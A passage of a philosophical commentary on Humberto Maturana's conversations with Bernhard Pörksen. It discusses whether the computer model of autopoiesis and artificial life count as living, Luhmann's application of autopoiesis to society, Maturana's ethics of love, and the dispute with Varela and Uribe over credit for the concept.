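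One response is to deny that the ring is autopoietic, and attempts to rebuild the model give this some support. McMullin (1997) compared the published algorithm with the published results and found significant discrepancies. With Varela's permission, he also examined the old FORTRAN source code and found a rule that no description of the model had mentioned. It stops free links from bonding when they are near an existing chain. Without it, the links inside a ring tend to bond to one another, and bonded links cannot move, so they cannot repair the ring. In *Rediscovering computational autopoiesis*, McMullin and Varela report that this rule was essential. With it, their new version produced rings that formed spontaneously and persisted, and they still called these rings autopoietic.

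Von Kamp (2002) disagrees in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis supervised by McMullin. He argues that a ring stops being a bounded unit when it breaks, so closing the gap creates a new unit rather than repairing the old one. This seems too strict, since real cells survive small tears in their membranes. His better argument is that nothing on the grid produces the catalyst, although the catalyst makes every link. Varela, Maturana and Uribe had allowed for permanent parts that the system needs but does not make, an exception von Kamp suspects they added to accommodate the catalyst.

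By 2000, McMullin had also changed his mind, concluding that the original model did not seem properly autopoietic. He was unsure, though, whether autopoiesis is simply harder to achieve than autocatalysis.

However, these faults do not refute Pörksen's objection. Von Kamp extended the model so that its cells could grow and divide, and concluded that the new cells were autopoietic. They are still patterns in a computer, so anyone who thinks the original ring was not alive will probably think the same of them.

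### The puppeteer

Maturana does not argue about the catalyst, but says that the model was an illustration, not a proof, and is certainly not a living system. He compares the computer to the puppeteer in a puppet theatre, because it drives elements that would move by themselves in a living system. Molecules need no hidden power to move them. In the English version they move themselves "by thermal agitation", the random jostling of molecules in anything warm, and in the German version because of a supply of energy.

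The difference matters because a computer also has a supply of energy. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of metabolism. In the weakest sense, metabolism is mere dependence on energy. Simulated creatures have this, since they disappear when the computer loses power. In the second sense, an individual has its own stock of energy to use for its activities, like the robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, which recharged their own batteries. In the third sense, which Boden takes to be the biologist's, an organism uses energy to build and maintain its own body, which no simulated creature does. The German reply would need the third sense to succeed. The English reply identifies something peculiar to molecules, but that is not enough for life either, because the molecules in a dead cell also jostle.

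Whether the reply follows depends on which definition of autopoiesis one uses. In the conversation Maturana confines it to networks of molecules, so the ring doesn't qualify and he doesn't need the puppeteer. But in 1974 he, Varela and Uribe said that one could replace physical space with any space, and molecules with "entities endowed with some properties", and still get the same behaviour. The demand for molecules that move themselves is an addition to that earlier definition.

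A better reading of the reply relies on the word "produce". When an enzyme joins two molecules, its shape and electrical charges help to bring about the reaction. On the grid, the program looks up what lies next to a catalyst, deletes two units of substrate and writes in a link, so the catalyst contributes only its position. The program produces all the elements, so they do not produce one another, and the ring would fail the definition in any space. Bich and Arnellos (2012) defend a related view in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, arguing that autopoiesis can occur only in domains whose components transform one another as molecules do.

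A defender of the model could answer that the program is more like the laws of nature than a puppeteer. A puppeteer decides on each gesture, whereas the program applies the same rules everywhere and contains no instruction to build a ring. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it does not show that the ring is alive. Unlike a law of nature, the program needs an extra device to move the molecules, and that device neither makes nor repairs itself.

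How much this matters depends on how abstract a definition of life we accept. Von Kamp quotes the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who pointed out that leaving enough of the material out of the definition makes a living computer possible by definition. Varela faces this difficulty in *Patterns of Life* (1997). He wants to describe living systems "without essential reference to the material components", but he also says that simulations can only be "a help, not a reconstitution".

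Some researchers accepted the abstract kind of definition. The biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program called Tierra, in which strings of code copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer memory. Hayles's *Narratives of Artificial Life* describes how Ray started it with a single 80-byte string and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced an ecology, including parasites that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of other strings. Ray regarded such strings as a form of life. They could reasonably count as alive under a list of features that began with reproduction and evolution, but they don't meet Maturana's definition, because they copy a pattern without making the material that carries it.

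### Artificial life made of molecules

Maturana tells Pörksen that attempts to create artificial life will "undoubtedly succeed" and that people will be able to build autopoietic systems out of molecules. His objection to calling a computer alive is therefore not that people made it. He says the attempts hold "terrible risks" but doesn't say what the risks are.

In 1974 he, Varela and Uribe had already suggested that chemists could begin with a liposome, a tiny bubble with a fatty membrane. Reactions that were possible only inside the bubble would produce the membrane's molecules. According to Varela, the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi's group achieved something similar in the early 1990s. They made microscopic droplets of water coated with soap-like molecules, and a reaction inside the droplets produced more of the coating. Luisi claimed that droplets of this general kind were alive, although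 they had no genes. A bacterium is much harder to make. Von Kamp noted in January 2002 that nobody had yet assembled one from its components, although these were readily available.

Maturana distinguishes organisms from machines somewhat differently in *Metadesign*, an earlier essay dated August 1997. There he calls living systems molecular machines that produce themselves, and says that robots differ from them chiefly in their history. An engineer designs a robot and its surroundings to fit each other, whereas organisms and their surroundings have changed together over many generations.

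The two criteria lead to different conclusions about a cell built in a laboratory. By the conversation's criterion, it would be alive as soon as its network produced itself, while the essay's criterion implies that it would have something important in common with a robot, because it began as a design. The conversation's criterion seems better, because a manufactured cell with exactly the structure of an ordinary bacterium would feed and divide in the same way, and it would be odd to call only one of them alive.

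Maturana makes more use of history when he asks what makes someone human. He imagines a robot that behaves just as people do and shows emotions, self-consciousness and spiritual concerns. He argues that it would still not be a human being, because its body would have a different history. He thinks people may eventually build robots that openly behave like us. Such a robot might replace us, and humanity would then disappear as many other species have. "It matters and I do not want that to happen", he writes. He rejects the idea that evolution or progress obliges people to accept this outcome, and says the real question is what they want.

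A robot would not have to be alive to replace humanity in this way. In chapter I.6, Maturana says only that computers are not living systems. He and Pörksen do not discuss how capable computers may become.

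## Disputes over applying autopoiesis to society, and over who created it

Maturana introduced autopoiesis to explain what makes a cell or an organism alive. Other writers later applied the word to law, journalism, families and whole societies, and chapter I.7 of the conversations deals with his resistance to this. Maturana and Poerksen's contents list includes the headings "Imploring Erich Jantsch on bended knees" and "Human beings are indispensable".

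Jantsch was an astrophysicist who wanted to use autopoiesis to explain society. As Glanville retells the story from the book, Maturana went down on his knees in a restaurant and begged him not to, but Jantsch ignored him and made a reputation for himself. The story was in print before Maturana told it to Pörksen. Lohmüller (2017), in *Homo sapiens amans-amans oder wie lieben autopoietische Systeme?*, cites a 1997 book for von Foerster's account of a dinner where Maturana made the same plea on his knees. But von Foerster may have heard about the dinner from Maturana, his old friend, so his account may not independently confirm the story.

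Maturana explains his reasons in an interview with Pörksen, *Sind soziale Systeme autopoietisch?* (2001), a shortened extract from an earlier book, *Abschied vom Absoluten*. He says that people honour him as the inventor of autopoiesis, especially when he isn't present to tell them what he meant. The London School of Economics once invited him to a conference on whether social systems are autopoietic. After three days the organisers asked him for closing words, and he asked which features of a social system had made anyone raise the question. He explains that someone who begins by asking whether a house is autopoietic will look only for signs of autopoiesis, while someone who first asks what makes it a house is free to find that it is autopoietic or that it isn't. This is sensible advice about where to start, but it doesn't settle whether social systems are autopoietic.

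### Luhmann's theory of society

The best-known scholar to borrow from Maturana was Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist at Bielefeld. Gumbrecht (2006) writes in *Why Maturana?* that a German scholar who travels to Santiago to interview an ageing biologist need only mention Luhmann's name to explain the trip at home.

Luhmann adopted the concept in *Soziale Systeme* (1984), where he argued that society consists of communications that produce further communications. Gwozdz (2020), in *Autopoiesis als Modell interdiskursiver Selbstübersetzung*, explains that each communication combines three selections: a piece of information, the act of conveying it, and an understanding of it. For example, when a woman at a meeting says that the room is cold, she has picked this fact out of many and chosen to mention it rather than put on her coat. A colleague takes it as a request and offers to shut the window.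 Neither person produced this communication alone, because it required both her remark and his understanding. His offer then gives the others something to respond to. Her private reasons enter the exchange only if somebody mentions them.

In Luhmann's theory, people belong to the environment of society. Pörksen, in *Ist der Journalismus autopoietisch?*, quotes Luhmann's conclusion that social systems consist of communications, not of people or actions. Luhmann still thinks society needs people. Their bodies and minds are systems of their own, and society is structurally coupled to them.

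Law illustrates the theory's appeal. According to Whitaker's *Autopoiesis and Social Systems* (1995), Luhmann holds that a legal system is closed in its norms but open to facts. A court can consider a blood test or a bank statement, but only the law determines whether it counts as evidence and what follows from it. The legal system also continues when individual judges retire. Lohmüller thinks that by leaving people out, Luhmann gained a manageable subject and a very coherent theory but ignored essential parts of human interaction.

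### Molecules and communications

Maturana made his objections to Luhmann in person. He was a visiting professor at Bielefeld, in about 1990 by his own recollection, and the two men taught a seminar together. He thanked Luhmann for making him famous in Germany and told him that he disagreed with the way he used his ideas. The argument he gives in the 2001 interview has five steps:

1. In an autopoietic system, molecules produce molecules.
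2. They do this without outside help.
3. Luhmann replaces the molecules with communications.
4. Communications produce communications only with the help of people who communicate.
5. So the two cases are not alike, and Luhmann's substitution reduces people to a mere background.

Maturana seems right that society is not autopoietic in the biological sense. A defender of Luhmann could reply that a system may need something without containing it, as a cell needs food that is not part of it. But food provides the material for a cell's reactions, while the enzymes that carry them out belong to the cell, which also makes them. In a conversation, people do the speaking and understanding, and the conversation does not make the people. The computer model of a cell had a similar fault, because the program did the producing.

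A better defence of Luhmann is that he was generalising the concept. Maturana himself had once allowed for this, in his 1974 paper with Varela and Ricardo Uribe, and Whitaker says that during the 1970s Maturana treated autopoiesis as a general phenomenon that might extend beyond organisms. If Luhmann was generalising, we should judge his version by what it explains about society.

Varela also opposed the extension to society, but for a different reason. According to Whitaker, he distinguished autopoiesis from autonomy. An autonomous system is a network of interactions that keeps regenerating itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. An autopoietic system also produces its own components. Varela thought social systems could be autonomous but never autopoietic, and found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. Luhmann's account of law seems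 to need little more than autonomy in Varela's sense, so Luhmann could have kept most of it without using autopoiesis, which is a definition of life.

Applying the term "autopoiesis" to journalism can mislead. A system in Maturana's sense is either autopoietic or not, whereas a newspaper can depend on its advertisers to varying degrees. Pörksen points out that researchers who focus on how journalism follows its own rules may overlook the pressure of audience ratings and advertising. He also asks how anyone could observe communications without talking about the people who communicate.

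### Complaint and tyranny

Maturana also objects on moral grounds. He says that real people would complain if someone described them as an autopoietic network, and that denying them the chance to complain treats them as slaves. He considers a social system that rules out complaint on principle a tyranny. Pörksen suggests that Luhmann may have kept silent about human beings out of respect, because they are too varied for any description to capture. Maturana admits this is possible, but insists that even such a theory needs people who can protest at how it describes them.

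This argument moves too quickly from a theory to a government. A sociologist who studies communications doesn't stop anyone from complaining, as a dictator does by jailing his critics. A complaint is a communication, so Luhmann can include it in his theory, although he has less to say about the anger behind it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly accused Luhmann of a "methodical antihumanism". Pörksen responds that it might be better to test what a theory explains before condemning it morally, which seems fair.

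Maturana explained his worry in a conversation that Heiseler (2008) recorded after one of his talks. He recalls that when von Foerster first heard about autopoiesis, he called it fantastic and said that social systems were autopoietic. Maturana replied that, in that case, he wanted "to get out immediately", because he did not want to be part of an "embodiment of totality". If people were like cells in the body of society, they would have good reason to worry, since a body readily sacrifices its cells. Whitaker notes that, in *The Tree of Knowledge*, Maturana and Varela held that organisms leave their components very little autonomy, while human societies leave theirs a great deal.

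Luhmann, however, places people outside society rather than treating them as its cells. His defenders can argue that this protects people better than membership would, because no role in law or business then accounts for the whole person. Maturana's fear of totality is therefore a better answer to von Foerster's first reaction than to Luhmann.

### The worship of systems

Pörksen also asks about the physicist Fritjof Capra and other writers popular in the New Age movement. He thinks they have mixed science and spirituality into a "theology of networks", in which people revere the connectedness of things and cite science as their authority.

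Maturana answers by describing a young couple kissing outside the window. One can correctly describe the kiss in terms of hormones or systemic processes, but neither description captures the couple's love, which belongs to their relationship. Maturana therefore calls Capra a reductionist, a word people more often use for those who explain everything by molecules. In his view, Capra and others have merely replaced molecules with systems and made gods of them.

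Maturana's own work reached some of the same readers. Gwozdz quotes a review of the German edition of *The Tree of Knowledge* from 1987, in which the journalist Ulrich Schnabel suspected the publisher of trying to repeat the success of Capra's bestseller *Wendezeit*.

### The biology of love

Maturana had his own theory of social systems, though Škerlep points out in *Maturana pred Luhmannom* that it is less well known than Luhmann's. It begins with the individual, whom Maturana calls "the center and motor of social phenomena" in a 1980 text that Whitaker quotes. He also argues there that a worker under capitalism is not a member of the productive society he works for, because he cannot negotiate as an equal and must give up his autonomy to survive. Maturana was thus already using "social" in a strict sense, which helps to explain why he says that a tyranny is not a social system. But a tyranny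 also has courts, schools and newspapers, and a sociologist needs some way to describe how they work together.

The last part of the book is about love, by which Maturana means behaviour that accepts another person as legitimate without requiring them to earn that acceptance. Lohmüller draws on Maturana's other writings, most of them later than the conversations, to explain the idea. In these texts, an emotion is a bodily disposition that determines what someone can do at a given moment. A furious man, for example, may be unable to listen to an apology he would accept an hour later. With the psychologist Gerda Verden-Zöller, Maturana traced the human capacity for love to our long childhood and the closeness of mother and child. He regards love as the basic human emotion, and aggression and arrogance as departures from it.

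Lohmüller is not convinced by this last step, which reminds him of the biblical Fall and of Rousseau, with culture corrupting a good original nature. He prefers to say that humans are capable of all these ways of living and choose among them. This seems more plausible, but it means that we cannot rely on biology to settle the choice. Lohmüller also observes that a mixture of altruism and egoism seems to have served human evolution so far.

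Maturana calls his position an "ethics without morality", to judge by the heading of the book's final section. Lohmüller's account suggests that this means people consider how their actions affect others and the living world they depend on, and act out of love rather than because a rule commands it. In the 2004 introduction, Maturana draws a similar lesson from his account of mistakes and asks why anyone should be punished for one. His account is a good reason not to treat an honest mistake as a lie, but it does not excuse a nurse who gives the wrong drug because she couldn't be bothered to read the label, since we blame her for not checking.

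Andrew sees no great difference between Maturana's concept of love and what biologists call altruism. He mentions J. B. S. Haldane and W. D. Hamilton, who studied altruism in genetics, and Robert Axelrod, whose work on cooperation appeared in 1984. He allows that Maturana may mean a slightly deeper "meeting of minds".

The two ideas differ more than Andrew suggests. Altruism in the geneticists' sense means helping another in a way that reduces one's own chances of reproducing. A bee that dies defending the hive does this without accepting anyone as legitimate. A father may sacrifice a great deal for his daughter and still refuse to accept her choice of career. Still, Andrew's comparison reveals a gap in the theory. Hamilton showed how helpful behaviour can spread when it benefits relatives who share the helper's genes. A long childhood may explain how people learn to love, but it does not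 explain why more aggressive people would not have left more descendants.

### Therapy and education

Part II of the book, "Application of a theory", covers psychotherapy and education. Glanville finds this a little strange, and wonders whether Maturana has a double standard, applying his theory himself while discouraging others from doing so.

Andrew partly answers this in his review when he notes that these chapters draw on love rather than autopoiesis. Maturana can help a family without claiming that the family is a living system that produces itself. He can also apply structure determinism to each family member, since each is an organism. On that principle, a therapist can trigger a change in a client but cannot determine what it will be. Lohmüller asks whether a therapist can create a loving relationship from one side only. It seems that a therapist can accept a distrustful client as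 legitimate without the client's agreement, but mutual acceptance requires both people.

Maturana says that a teacher's means must not contradict the teacher's goals, according to the published summary of *Humberto R. Maturana and Francisco J. Varela on Science and the Humanities* (Gumbrecht, Maturana and colleagues, 2006). A teacher who wants pupils to think for themselves would then be wrong to demand that they repeat his opinions. This principle does not require calling a school autopoietic either.

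Glanville's suspicion is stronger when applied to Maturana's ethics. Lohmüller reads Maturana as justifying love by the tendency of autopoietic systems to continue their autopoiesis. On this reading, living things depend on one another, so preserving others helps to preserve oneself. Maturana avoids Luhmann's claim that society produces itself, but if Lohmüller is right, he still uses autopoiesis, a definition of life, to conclude how people should live together. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can often survive at someone else's expense.

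### Who created autopoiesis?

Glanville reports that Maturana tells Pörksen "why and how Varela was secondary". Varela could not respond to the book because he died in May 2001, two months after the conversations in Santiago.

The dates support part of Maturana's claim. He published *Biology of Cognition* alone in 1970, and Glanville calls it the "well spring of autopoiesis". When Glanville asked von Foerster and the cybernetician Gordon Pask where he could learn more about the concept, both sent him to that essay. But the idea was not wholly isolated, since Glanville had already heard of systems that seemed to behave in similar ways, which Pask was studying at the time. Maturana's memory is the only evidence the conversations offer for the circle on the blackboard in 1963 and the invention of the word around 1970.

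The theory was published as joint work. The 1974 paper lists Varela, Maturana and Uribe, in that order, while the 1980 book lists Maturana before Varela. The dispute over the frog paper shows that the order of names is poor evidence of who did what. Gwozdz says that Maturana and Varela stopped writing together after *The Tree of Knowledge*, which first appeared in Spanish in 1984.

Varela's statements about the theory show an independent contribution. In a passage quoted by Whitaker, Varela insists that autopoiesis is one case of autonomy and not another name for it. Whitaker adds that Varela's attempt to formalize autonomy rigorously caused a minor split between him and Maturana in the 1970s. This doesn't establish who first thought of autopoiesis, but it is hard to regard someone who revised the theory in this way as merely an assistant.

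Ricardo Uribe (not the Gabriela Uribe of the colour research) gets even less attention. Glanville understands that Uribe built the computer simulation, and complains that he "as usual remains obscured". Maturana most likely gives him little place in his history of the idea because he considers the simulation an illustration. This probably undervalues the work. The model needed the unpublished rule that McMullin later found in the code, so whoever wrote the program had solved a problem that the definition alone did not. Glanville also owns a duplicated draft of the paper with all three names on it, which suggests that Uribe was not a late addition.

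Glanville says none of the "grand old men" of second-order cybernetics, which studies observers as well as the systems they observe, was especially generous to younger colleagues, and he partly blames the unpleasantness on this. He also thinks a brilliant student of a brilliant master will always struggle for recognition. That may explain why the dispute arose, but not who was right. The published papers show that Maturana was working on circular organisation before the joint paper, and that Varela and Uribe helped make it a defined concept with a working model. Only letters or marked-up drafts from the early 1970s could show who contributed which part of the definition.
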